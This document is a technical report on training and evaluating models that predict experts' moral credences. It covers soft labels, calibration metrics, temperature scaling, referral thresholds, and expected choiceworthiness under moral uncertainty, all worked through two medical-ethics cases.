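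- Entropy correlation measures whether the model is less certain on the cases where the experts' label is less certain. It ignores which answer the model prefers and how confident it is overall.
- Soft accuracy, which Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose, is the overlap between the two distributions. With two answers it equals 1 − |*p* − *q*|. When a model can't tell several cases apart, this measure favours the median of their labels over the mean, so a few dissenting labels may have no effect.

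The next table shows these measures for a test set in which half the cases are like Case A, with a mean credence of 0.55, and half are like Case B, with 0.80. The correlation is undefined for a model that gives every case the same output.

| Outputs for A and B | ECE, majority labels | ECE, mean credences | Squared difference | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.80 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
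| 0.675 and 0.675 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.04 | undefined |
| 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.45 and 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.185 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.115 | 0.91 | undefined |

The model in the second row gives every case the overall average, so it is perfectly calibrated against the mean credences but useless for telling a close case from a clear one. The model in the fourth row has a perfect entropy correlation even though it always gives the wrong answer the higher probability. Both problems raise the squared difference and the KL divergence. Squared difference is highest for the model with reversed answers, while KL divergence is highest for the one whose probabilities are all close to 0 or 1.

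A formula from weather forecasting shows what calibration alone leaves out. If all the outputs in a band are equal, the average squared difference is

$$\text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{variance of the labels}$$

Resolution measures how far the average labels in the different bands lie from the overall average. In the table, the labels have a variance of 0.016. The model in the first row has a resolution of 0.016, and subtracting this from the variance leaves 0. The model in the second row has a resolution of 0, so the full 0.016 remains.

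No single score is enough to evaluate a model's predicted distributions. Kurniawan and colleagues asked expert annotators which predicted distributions they preferred and compared their choices with the scores. One of the soft measures matched the experts' preferences best, but the match was only modest.

### Tests on moral data

Falk and Lapesa (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*. They used three standard datasets in which annotators had marked the moral foundations in a text, such as care and fairness, or human values, such as being polite or honest. They trained two older language models, RoBERTa (2019) and Flan-T5 (2022), in several ways and measured how well the models' uncertainty matched the variation in people's answers. RoBERTa was better calibrated to this variation when they trained it with a soft loss, which uses the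 spread of answers instead of one label. In the calibrated models, uncertainty also rose with two of the features that made people disagree, the complexity of a text and its positive or negative tone.

This agrees with the Scruples experiment, in which training on vote shares slightly lowered the cross-entropy. But recognising that a text is about fairness is different from judging whether an action is fair. The finding also comes from a small model, and larger ones may respond differently. Studies of newer models often don't measure calibration. Skorski and Landowska, for example, model the annotators' disagreement but report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on texts with a moral theme and its accuracy on texts without one. This measure doesn't reflect how confident the model was.

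*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compares 22 newer language models with people on dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. Each model was prompted 60 times per dilemma, with varied wording and order, and the share of its answers that favoured breaking the rule served as its probability. A survey of 132 people provided the corresponding shares for 20 of the dilemmas. The paper sorts both sets of shares into three bands (below 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6, and above 0.6) and measures agreement as the proportion of dilemmas for which the model and the people fell into the same band.

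The dilemmas also came in altered versions. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with relatives or friends. The last three columns give the correlation between changes in each model's probability and changes in people's choices, for the best-matching model from each of six providers.

| Model and release year | Agreement | Benefits | Suffering | Relationship |
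|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B (2023) | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted how it would respond when they were changed. OpenHermes agreed least with people, yet its responses to benefits and suffering matched theirs best. On average, people's choices shifted most when the dilemma involved someone close to them (12 percentage points) and least when it spelled out the benefits (8 points). For most of the models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

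The bands are too wide to measure calibration, since a model that gives 0.61 and one that gives 0.99 count as the same. The human shares are also rough, because each participant saw only one of up to four versions of a dilemma. If the versions were evenly distributed, about 33 people judged each. With so few people, a dilemma that truly divides the public 50 to 50 would land outside the middle band more than a quarter of the time. The models are several generations behind those of late 2026. Still, the results are useful for testing because they show that a model can match the experts on Case A as written but respond quite differently from them once the description adds that the brother already knows about the gene.

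### Separating doubt from corrected answers

The controlled comparisons of training labels come from other tasks, such as recognising digits and comparing sentences. They show how labels and measures behave, but the effects may be much larger or smaller for moral judgements.

When a builder replaces old verdicts with a new panel's credences, the new labels record doubt and may also correct some of the old answers. Pavlovic and colleagues separated these two effects with their relabelled digits by training a third model on the new majority labels. This model's gain over the one trained on the original labels comes from correction, and any further gain from training on the soft labels comes from recording doubt.

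Relabelling changed the majority answer for about 3 per cent of the ordinary digits and 33 per cent of the ambiguous ones. The results below are for LeNet, the most capable of three small image networks. Accuracy gains are in percentage points, and an image counts as disputed if annotators gave it different labels.

| Test images | Accuracy gain from correction | Further gain from soft labels | KL divergence, new majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
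|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| Ordinary, disputed | −0.2 | +2.9 | 1.661 | 0.669 |
| Ambiguous, unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 | 0.266 | 0.262 |
| Ambiguous, disputed | +4.4 | +4.4 | 0.905 | 0.479 |

Accuracy on the unanimous ambiguous digits rose by almost 19 points with soft labels, but comparison with the third model shows that nearly 15 of those points came from fixing wrong answers. The improvement in KL divergence was large on disputed images and roughly zero on unanimous ones, as one would expect if the soft labels taught the network where people disagree. An average over all the images would have obscured this difference, so a tester should report clear and disputed cases separately.

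The networks trained on soft labels also had an advantage because the test used the same kind of labels. However, their accuracy, which depends only on the preferred answer, improved too.

### What label smoothing can replace

Label smoothing needs no extra annotation, so expert probabilities are worth collecting only if they do better than smoothed majority labels. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared smoothed majority labels with vote shares on 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million parameters, on majority labels, on majority labels with different amounts of smoothing (*ε*), and on vote shares.

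| Training label | ECE, majority labels | ECE, vote shares | Squared difference | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.118 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, *ε* = 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, *ε* = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed, *ε* = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.068 | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Vote share | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.079 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

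The first two columns repeat the worked example with real data. The model trained on vote shares has nearly three times the calibration error of the model trained on majority labels when both are measured against majority labels, but about a third of the error when both are measured against vote shares. Their accuracy is nearly the same, at 77.8 and 76.9 per cent.

Smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence by making an overconfident model less confident. It did not improve entropy correlation, because it softens every label equally. Kohli also divided the test items into thirds by how much people disagreed. With *ε* at 0.5, smoothing did better than vote shares on the most disputed third (a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167) but far worse on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121).

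Part of the advantage of vote shares could come from testing on the same annotators who supplied the training labels. Kohli checked this by training on 80 of the 100 annotators and testing on the other 20. Vote shares still beat the best smoothed labels on KL divergence (0.171 against 0.212) and entropy correlation (0.577 against 0.417).

Collins and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs. On their calibration measure, which counted the most popular label as correct, artificial uniform labels and labels built from people's percentages both scored 0.203, while hard labels scored 0.277. Only cross-entropy showed a difference between the artificial labels and the human ones, so a team that tested calibration alone would have seen no advantage in asking people for percentages.

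In another comparison, they ignored the percentages people had given and split the probability equally between each person's two most likely answers. This increased the cross-entropy only from 1.28 to 1.30, well within the margin of error. Much of the benefit in their study may therefore have come from knowing which answers people considered plausible, rather than from the percentages. That wouldn't help with a two-answer moral question, where an equal split gives every doubtful case 0.5.

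A large percentage improvement in entropy correlation can also leave the correlation weak. Singh and colleagues report that training on vote shares strengthened the correlation by 61 per cent on average. On the sentence pairs that Kohli also used, it more than doubled, from 0.130 to 0.284, but a correlation of 0.284 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation. Singh and colleagues kept their language model fixed, whereas Kohli adjusted the whole model, which may explain why Kohli's correlations were so much higher.

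### How many experts the test and the training need

Kohli also trained models on vote shares from random subsets of the annotators. Using vote shares from all the annotators gave better results than using majority labels, and the next table shows how much of that improvement each subset size achieved. The second dataset contains 990 chatbot conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe, a task closer to moral judgement than comparing sentences.

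| Annotators per item | KL divergence, sentence pairs | Entropy correlation, sentence pairs | KL divergence, safety | Entropy correlation, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Five votes per case gave most of the improvement in KL divergence, but weren't enough to teach the model which cases are close. Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mainly on the majority's share, which a few votes can estimate, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same gap appears in the safety data, where there are only two answers and the majority's share determines the entropy. Part of the reason is probably that the models trained on majority labels were so overconfident that even crude soft labels corrected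 most of the error. The percentages may also overstate how well small groups of annotators do, because in the experiment with sentence pairs Kohli always used all 100 annotators to decide when to stop training, which a real project with five experts couldn't do.

Estimating a profession's mean credence should take fewer experts than estimating its vote share. Suppose the whole profession's credences follow the earlier bell curve, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With five experts, the estimate of the mean credence is typically off by about 0.045, and the estimate of the vote share by about 0.21. Matching the precision of five credences would take about 107 votes. This assumes that experts can report their credences accurately, which none of these experiments tested on moral questions.

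The same sampling error affects the test. If a model predicted the whole profession's opinion perfectly, its average squared difference from panels of five would still be 0.002 for mean credences and 0.043 for vote shares. A tester who compares a model with five votes per case could easily mistake this error for a fault in the model.

### Correcting the probabilities after training

If a test shows that a model is too confident, engineers often correct it by dividing all its scores by a number called the temperature. They choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on a separate set of labelled cases, so the result depends on those labels.

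Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, demonstrated the problem on artificial data. Two of the three groups of points had an unambiguous label, and in the third, 70 per cent of annotators would choose one label and 30 per cent another. Tao and colleagues trained a small network on the majority labels, then fitted a temperature to majority labels too. The fitted temperature was 0.62, and a temperature below 1 makes a model more confident. It reduced the ECE against majority labels from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent. But the ECE rose from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent when measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators' distribution, where the minority answer counted as correct 30 per cent of the time in the ambiguous group. Two other standard corrections had almost the same effect.

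The model that gives 0.70 for cases like A and 0.95 for cases like B shows why. Its preferred answer always matches the majority, so fitting a temperature to majority labels pushes both outputs towards 1. If the builder instead fits the temperature to the mean credences of 0.55 and 0.80, the best value is about 2.25, and the outputs become 0.59 and 0.79. These are much closer to the mean credences but not exact, because no single temperature fits both cases: Case A needs 4.2 and Case B needs 2.1.

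Tao and colleagues found that fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen annotator's vote per item worked as well as fitting it to the full distribution of votes. Their most flexible method, which uses the full distribution, reduced the error against annotators' labels by 55 to 87 per cent compared with a temperature fitted to majority labels. The four datasets covered photographs, sentence pairs and two kinds of skin image, though the annotations for the skin images were simulated. A builder who wants calibrated credences should instead fit to credences, because randomly chosen votes would move the output for Case A towards 0.8.

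### When soft labels lower the scores

In Kohli's experiment, every comparison with the vote shares improved, so the higher ECE against majority labels was an effect of the metric. A higher ECE doesn't always have this explanation. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, trained models to recognise 28 emotions in Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people. They kept RoBERTa fixed, trained only a final layer, and compared four methods: a single layer, a layer with some of its inputs randomly switched off (dropout), an average of five separately trained layers, and their new method, which averaged 30 versions of the layer sampled during training.

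In each cell of the next table, the first number is for training on majority labels and the second is for training on vote shares. Lower is better throughout.

| Method | ECE, majority labels | Brier score, majority labels | Jensen–Shannon divergence from vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.061, 0.085 | 0.772, 0.788 | 0.520, 0.535 |
| Dropout | 0.077, 0.104 | 0.773, 0.790 | 0.524, 0.538 |
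| Average of five | 0.080, 0.107 | 0.763, 0.779 | 0.516, 0.528 |
| New sampling method | 0.248, 0.193 | 0.847, 0.826 | 0.491, 0.490 |

For the three standard methods, soft labels worsened both scores measured against majority labels. The metric could explain that, but not why the models also moved slightly further from the annotators' own distribution (last column). The models' uncertainty also tracked people's disagreement across emotions less closely, although the estimates are imprecise because there were only 23 emotions. So the worse scores reflect a real failure as well as the choice of metric.

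The models seem to have failed because their outputs were too spread out. Setting the temperature to about 0.7, which makes a model more confident, reduced the divergence for the standard methods from about 0.53 to between 0.47 and 0.48. Inoshita and Ueno don't give these figures for models trained on majority labels, so it isn't clear which kind of label would give the lower divergence after this correction. They also didn't isolate the cause. The vote shares are noisy because there were so few annotators and so many emotions, and a single trained layer may not be able to predict them well.

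The new method had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence before any temperature correction, but its KL divergence was 2.33, compared with 1.51 to 1.54 for the standard methods. It gave almost no probability to some answers that a minority had chosen. A moral model with the same fault would give almost no probability to the dissenter's judgement in Case B, and a tester who reported only the Jensen–Shannon divergence might miss this.

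Soft labels can also raise a model's scores against majority labels. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) used 1,015 images of prostate tissue that 54 pathologists helped to label. Three of them marked detailed features in each image, and each feature belongs to one of three broad Gleason patterns, which indicate how aggressive a cancer is. The study used a Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and labelled areas from 0 to 1, averaged over the classes.

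When the team translated predictions of the detailed features into Gleason patterns, models trained on majority labels scored 0.168 and models trained on soft labels scored 0.625. The two kinds of label did about equally well when the team trained models on the Gleason patterns directly. Pathologists mostly agreed on these broad patterns, with a clear majority for 97.5 per cent of the relevant pixels, compared with 86.4 per cent for the detailed features. The models trained on majority labels for the detailed features did not have the remaining 13.6 per cent to learn from, so their low score may come partly from missing data rather than from the labels' failure to record uncertainty.

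The models still never ranked some rare features first, including a type of dead tissue that matters for judging a patient's risk. They gave these features some probability, but a score or picture based only on the most likely answer can't show that. Mittmann and colleagues call this a blind spot in research on soft labels.

### A short test protocol

For a model that should predict experts' mean credences, a tester could proceed as follows.

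1. Before training, choose the main measure and write it down, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one later. The average squared difference from the mean credences is a good default, with KL divergence as a check for false certainty.
2. Set aside test cases that play no part in training, in choosing a temperature or in deciding when to stop. Keep different versions of the same case together, and if possible ask experts who supplied no training labels to judge them.
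3. Train the same model on majority labels from the same experts, and again on smoothed majority labels. Also score a "model" that gives every case the average training label. Expert credences should beat all three.
4. Report the calibration gap against the mean credences in each band, with the number of cases. If outputs typically miss by 0.15, the average gap in a band of 25 cases is uncertain by about 0.03. Add the entropy correlation to check whether the model can tell which cases are close.
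5. Give separate results for cases in which the experts are confident and agree, cases in which they share the same doubt, and cases in which they contradict one another.
6. Compare the model with individual experts. In Case A, an expert's credence differs from the average of the other four by 0.08 on average, and in Case B by 0.28. A model that misses by 0.15 is therefore worse than a typical expert on the first case and better on the second.
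7. Change one morally relevant fact in some of the cases, ask the experts again, and check whether the model's output moves in the same direction and by a similar amount.
8. Repeat the training with several random starting points, report the range of results, and read the cases with the largest errors.

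## From a probability to a decision

A model that passes these tests gives about 0.55 for Case A and 0.80 for Case B, but the hospital still needs a rule for turning those numbers into actions. If the rule is to pick the more likely answer, the system permits any action with a probability above 0.5, so the doctor may tell the brother in Case A and switch off the ventilator in Case B. A model trained on vote shares gives 0.8 for both cases and a model trained on majority labels gives nearly 1, so they permit both actions too. Under this rule, collecting credences doesn't change either decision.

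### When one mistake is worse than the other

Picking the likelier answer is sensible if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The system can wrongly permit an action that is impermissible, or wrongly withhold permission for one that is permissible. Suppose the hospital decides that the first mistake costs 3, the second costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that the action is permissible, the expected cost is 3(1 − *p*) for permitting it and *p* for withholding permission. Permitting is cheaper when

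$$3(1-p) < p, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > 0.75$$

For any two costs, the decision threshold is

$$t = \frac{\text{cost of wrongly permitting}}{\text{cost of wrongly permitting} + \text{cost of wrongly withholding}}$$

With the mean credences as probabilities, the two cases now come apart:

| | Case A (0.55) | Case B (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of permitting | 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 | 3 × 0.20 = 0.60 |
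| Expected cost of withholding | 1 × 0.55 = 0.55 | 1 × 0.80 = 0.80 |
| Cheaper choice | Withhold | Permit |

Models trained on vote shares or majority labels still permit both actions, because 0.8 and 1 are above the 0.75 threshold. In Case A, permitting the action has an expected loss of 1.35 under the experts' own credences, compared with 0.55 for staying silent.

The choice between credences and vote shares changes the action in Case A only if the threshold lies between 0.55 and 0.8. That happens when wrongly permitting is between about 1.2 and 4 times as bad as wrongly withholding. In Case B the two numbers are equal, so they always lead to the same action.

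The verdict on Case B is also fragile because 0.80 is only just above the threshold, so the rule for combining the experts' answers can change the decision. Counting the dissenter twice gives a label of 0.71, and the system would leave the ventilator on. Averaging in log-odds gives 0.88, and the system would permit switching it off.

Hard labels could also give the right decision in both cases if the form stated how bad each kind of mistake would be and asked what the doctor should do. In Case A, all five experts would then withhold permission, because none has a credence above 0.75, even though four of them voted "permissible". In Case B, four of the five would permit. But these answers would hold for only one weighting of the mistakes. A hospital that later changed the weighting would have to ask everyone again, whereas credences work with any threshold.

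### Referring close cases

The system can also refer a case to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for doing so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Suppose again that either mistake carries a loss of 1, and that each referral carries a loss of 0.3 in staff time and delay. The expected loss from deciding automatically is then the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Under Chow's rule, the system refers the case when this loss is above 0.3, which happens when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7.

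In Case A, the better automatic decision has an expected loss of 0.45, so the system using credences refers the case. In Case B, the expected loss is only 0.20, so the system decides. A system using vote shares would calculate an expected loss of 0.20 in both cases and refer neither. Credences can therefore lead to a different outcome from vote shares even when both mistakes are equally bad, provided that the loss assigned to a referral is between 0.20 and 0.45. If it is less than 0.20, both systems refer both cases.

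The rule doesn't always need precise probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a referral carries a penalty of 0.2, a system only has to determine whether a probability is above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Better labels for clear cases may therefore improve a calibration score without changing any decisions.

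When the two kinds of error have unequal losses, the cases that most need a person are those near the decision threshold, which may be far from 0.5. Suppose wrongly permitting has a loss of 3, wrongly withholding permission a loss of 1, and a referral a loss of *r*. The system then refers every case whose probability of being permissible is between *r* and 1 − *r*/3. At *r* = 0.3 it refers both cases. At *r* = 0.58 the limits are 0.58 and 0.81, so it refers Case B and withholds permission in Case A, although the experts have far more doubt about Case A.

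Chow's rule also ignores disagreement between experts. With equal costs, it decides Case B automatically, even though one expert thinks that switching off the ventilator is probably wrong. A hospital that wants a person to review every such case needs a second rule, based on how much the experts' credences vary.

Unfamiliar cases need their own rule too. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where the right answer is unclear, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. Most discriminative models can support only the first, because they don't represent how cases arise. One remedy is a separate filter that compares each new case with the training cases and sends unusual ones to a person before the model gives a probability.

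### Plotting errors against the share decided

Referring more cases should lower the error rate among the rest, and a risk–coverage curve shows whether it does. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes how to produce the curve for a system that classifies cervical smears. The tester chooses a share of cases to keep, keeps those in which the model is most confident, and refers the rest. The tester then calculates the error rate among the cases kept, and repeats this for every possible share to get the curve.

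Suppose a model judges 100 cases, with a confidence of 0.95 in the first 20, 0.85 in the next 20, and so on down to 0.55. If it is well calibrated, its error rates in the five groups are 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 per cent. Now suppose instead that half the cases in the first group are unfamiliar, and the model is only guessing on them despite its high confidence.

| Share decided | Errors, well calibrated | Errors, with unfamiliar cases |
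|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 10% | 21% |
| 60% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 26% |
| 100% | 25% | 29.5% |

In the second column, referring more of the low-confidence cases steadily lowers the error rate. In the third, referring 80 per cent of the cases barely lowers it, because the model has very high confidence in some of the cases it judges worst.

Overconfidence can also do harm without changing the curve. If the first model's scores were all twice as large as they should be, its confidence would run from 0.997 down to 0.60, but the order of the cases would stay the same. A system that decides every case with confidence above 0.7 would decide 80 cases instead of 60, and its error rate would rise from 15 to 20 per cent. The error rate calculated from the model's own probabilities would be only 9 per cent. Correcting the temperature fixes this problem but not the errors on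 unfamiliar cases, because with two possible answers, dividing all the scores by the same number never changes the order of the cases.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found much the same in experiments with photographs of 100 kinds of object. Fitting a temperature improved calibration but barely changed the curve. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the curve most, because it changed the order of the cases. When the test data differed from the training data, as with tissue images from another hospital, the curve fell further behind that of a model with an ideal ordering, and the classifiers gave wrong answers with high confidence.

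These curves need a definition of an error. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) uses them for predictions of case outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights, where a prediction is correct if it matches the court's decision. On a moral dataset, the tester would probably use majority labels, which count permitting as correct in both Case A and Case B. The system would then get no credit for referring Case A. A fairer curve plots the average expected loss according to the experts' credences. If all errors have equal loss and a referral has a loss of 0.3, the average is 0.325 when the system decides both cases and 0.25 when it refers Case A and decides Case B.

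### What an expected cost means

Multiplying a cost by a probability makes sense if the probability is someone's credence that the action is wrong. If all the experts accept the same costs, using their mean credence gives the average of their individual expected costs, but using an average in log-odds doesn't. In Case B, the expected cost of permitting is 0.15, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15 for the four experts who approve, and 2.25 for the dissenter. The average is 0.60, as in the table.

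A vote share measures how many experts chose a label, not how likely the action is to be wrong. Suppose five experts each have a credence of 0.51 that an action is permissible, and all vote "permissible". Using the vote share of 1 as the probability gives an expected cost of 0 for permitting the action, although every expert would calculate 1.47 for permitting it and only 0.51 for withholding it. The calculation is legitimate if the cost of 3 stands for the trouble caused when a member of the ethics committee objects. A vote share of 0.8 for "permissible" then correctly gives a probability of 0.2 that a randomly chosen member will vote against the action. Used this way, the threshold protects the hospital from objections, which may have little to do with whether the action is wrong.

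The costs are themselves moral judgements. Costs of 3 and 1 may suit Case A, where the doctor can still tell the brother next week but can never take the information back. They are harder to defend in Case B, where wrongly withholding means ventilating a man against his will. *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care* (Wilkinson, 2017) describes a real case from 2002, in which a paralysed woman of 45 asked her doctors to disconnect her ventilator. Psychiatrists had found her competent, but the doctors refused, and she was treated against her wishes for more than a year before a British court supported her. Someone who thinks that ventilating a patient against their will is three times as bad as wrongly switching off a ventilator would set the threshold at 0.25. The system could then have permitted the action in Case B even if the experts had thought it probably wrong.

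Some people reject such trade-offs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person should judge an action with a tiny risk of killing one. Treating the wrong as infinitely bad would put the threshold at 1, and since a sigmoid never reaches 1, the system would never permit anything. Treating it as finitely bad implies that a small enough risk is acceptable. A hospital that regards some actions as absolutely forbidden should exclude them with a separate rule.

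### Learning the costs from decisions

People often find it hard to say how much worse one mistake is than another, but their decisions may reveal it. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows mathematically that the informative decisions are those made under uncertainty. Nobody would quarantine a traveller after a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision doesn't reveal how someone weighs public health against freedom. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on that trade-off.

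They first prove that the four losses, one for each combination of decision and correct answer, can be reduced to a single number, the decision threshold. An observer who knows the probability a person assigns in each case can then look for the probability at which the person's decisions switch. For example, if an expert has a credence of 0.60 in Case A and would still keep silent, her threshold is at least 0.60, so she considers wrongly telling at least 1.5 times as bad as wrongly keeping silent. If an expert has a credence of 0.95 in Case B and would switch off the ventilator, the observer learns only that she considers wrongly doing so at most 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing.

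To find the threshold to within *ε*, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough to observe *m* decisions, where

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{d\,\varepsilon}$$

Here *d* measures how common cases are near the threshold, and equals 1 if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When *d* is 1, finding a threshold to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes 74 decisions. For a threshold of 0.75, this would place the cost ratio between 2.3 and 4. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes about 740 decisions, and if every case is certain, no number of decisions is enough. A dataset such as ETHICS, which leaves out contested cases, would therefore be a poor source for learning how people weigh mistakes.

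The result depends on several conditions:

- The person chooses between two options, one case at a time, and minimises expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people often depart from this.
- The observer knows how likely each answer is to be correct, given what the person saw.
- Enough cases fall close to the threshold on both sides.

The first condition can be relaxed somewhat. A busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate and make the best decisions she can from those. If the observer knows which facts she uses, he needs to see about as many decisions as before. If not, the number he needs grows much faster with the desired precision, and the proof requires a further technical assumption.

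The second condition is the main obstacle for moral judgements. In the paper's running example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat someone for a heart attack, and medical data can show how often patients with given symptoms are having one. But no data show how often telling a brother is permissible. A builder could instead use the expert's own credence, asking her for it along with her decision in each case. This seems workable, but the paper contains no experiment with people, and any error in the credences would carry over to the costs.

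The method can also reveal double standards. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating a doctor's threshold separately for different groups of patients, such as those with and without insurance. Different thresholds would show that the doctor weighs the same mistakes differently depending on the patient's group.

### When moral theories disagree about the stakes

The calculations so far assume one set of costs, but moral theories can disagree about how much is at stake as well as about what is right. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, a rule that William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), takes both into account. Each theory *t* gives an action *a* a score *v*, which says how strongly the theory favours or opposes it. The rule weights each score by the person's credence *c* in the theory and picks the action with the highest total:

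$$\text{EC}(a) = \sum_t c(t)\,v_t(a)$$

Suppose the expert in Case A, who gives equal weight to deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, has learned that the brother doesn't know about the gene. Telling him scores −3 under deontology and 0 under each of the other two theories, while silence scores 0 under deontology and −1 under each of the others. Telling him then has an expected choiceworthiness of −1 and silence has −0.67, so the doctor should keep silent. If telling him scored −1.5 under deontology, its expected choiceworthiness would be −0.5, and the doctor should speak. The decision depends on whether breaking a confidence is more than twice as bad under deontology as leaving the brother unwarned is under each of the other two theories.

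It is hard to see what could settle that question, since no theory includes a rule for converting its scores into another theory's. MacAskill and Ord therefore limit their claim to theories that have comparable scores and that measure how much better one option is than another, rather than only ranking the options.

Even comparable scores can give strange results. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which maximises the expected number of lives saved, and 0.01 in a deontological theory with a near-absolute duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger.

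| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against the theory it has almost complete confidence in. With these scores, it follows deontology unless its credence in deontology falls below about 1 in 9,000. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues prove that, under this rule, a theory with high enough stakes can determine the decision however little credence it has.

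The same thing can happen with a panel of experts. If the dissenter in Case B thinks that wrongly ending a life costs 10 instead of 3, the average expected cost of permitting rises from 0.60 to 1.65. Withholding still costs 0.80, so the system now leaves the ventilator on. Any cost above about 4.3 would change the outcome. It is debatable whether this is fanaticism or proper respect for a serious objection, since she is one of five experts and has a credence of 0.75 that the action is wrong. But if panel members set their own costs, whoever names the largest number has the most influence.

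One remedy is to rescale each theory's scores so that all theories have the same spread. With only two options, however, dividing by the standard deviation gives every theory the same gap between the better and the worse option. The stakes no longer affect the result, which becomes a vote weighted by credence. Szabo and colleagues object that some differences in scale are real, as with the prohibition of torture in international law, which holds whatever the consequences.

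They propose two other remedies. The first drops the most extreme scores for each action, up to a fixed share of the total credence at each end, and averages the rest. With a limit of 0.1, deontology has no effect on the decision and the robot goes left. The second uses the median score, weighted by credence, and they prove that it avoids fanaticism completely. But any theory with a credence above 0.5 then always determines the decision, however high the stakes are under the other theories. On an expert panel, the dissenter in Case B would also have no effect on the median, even if she thought the action was close to murder.

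### Systems that weigh moral theories

A few researchers have built systems on these ideas. In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) used people's choices to sort a population into a small number of groups with different moral preferences. The system used the size of each group as its credence in that group's outlook. In an illustration with policy choices, it sometimes picked a different policy than a system that was certain of a single outlook. Its credences resemble vote shares because they measure how common an outlook is, not how likely it is to be right.

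Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained three language models on the parts of ETHICS that deal with utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave the theories equal weight because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for each, and combined the outputs by expected choiceworthiness. On short everyday scenarios from ETHICS, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the results were:

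| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deontology | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism | 76.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
| All three combined | 82.3% |

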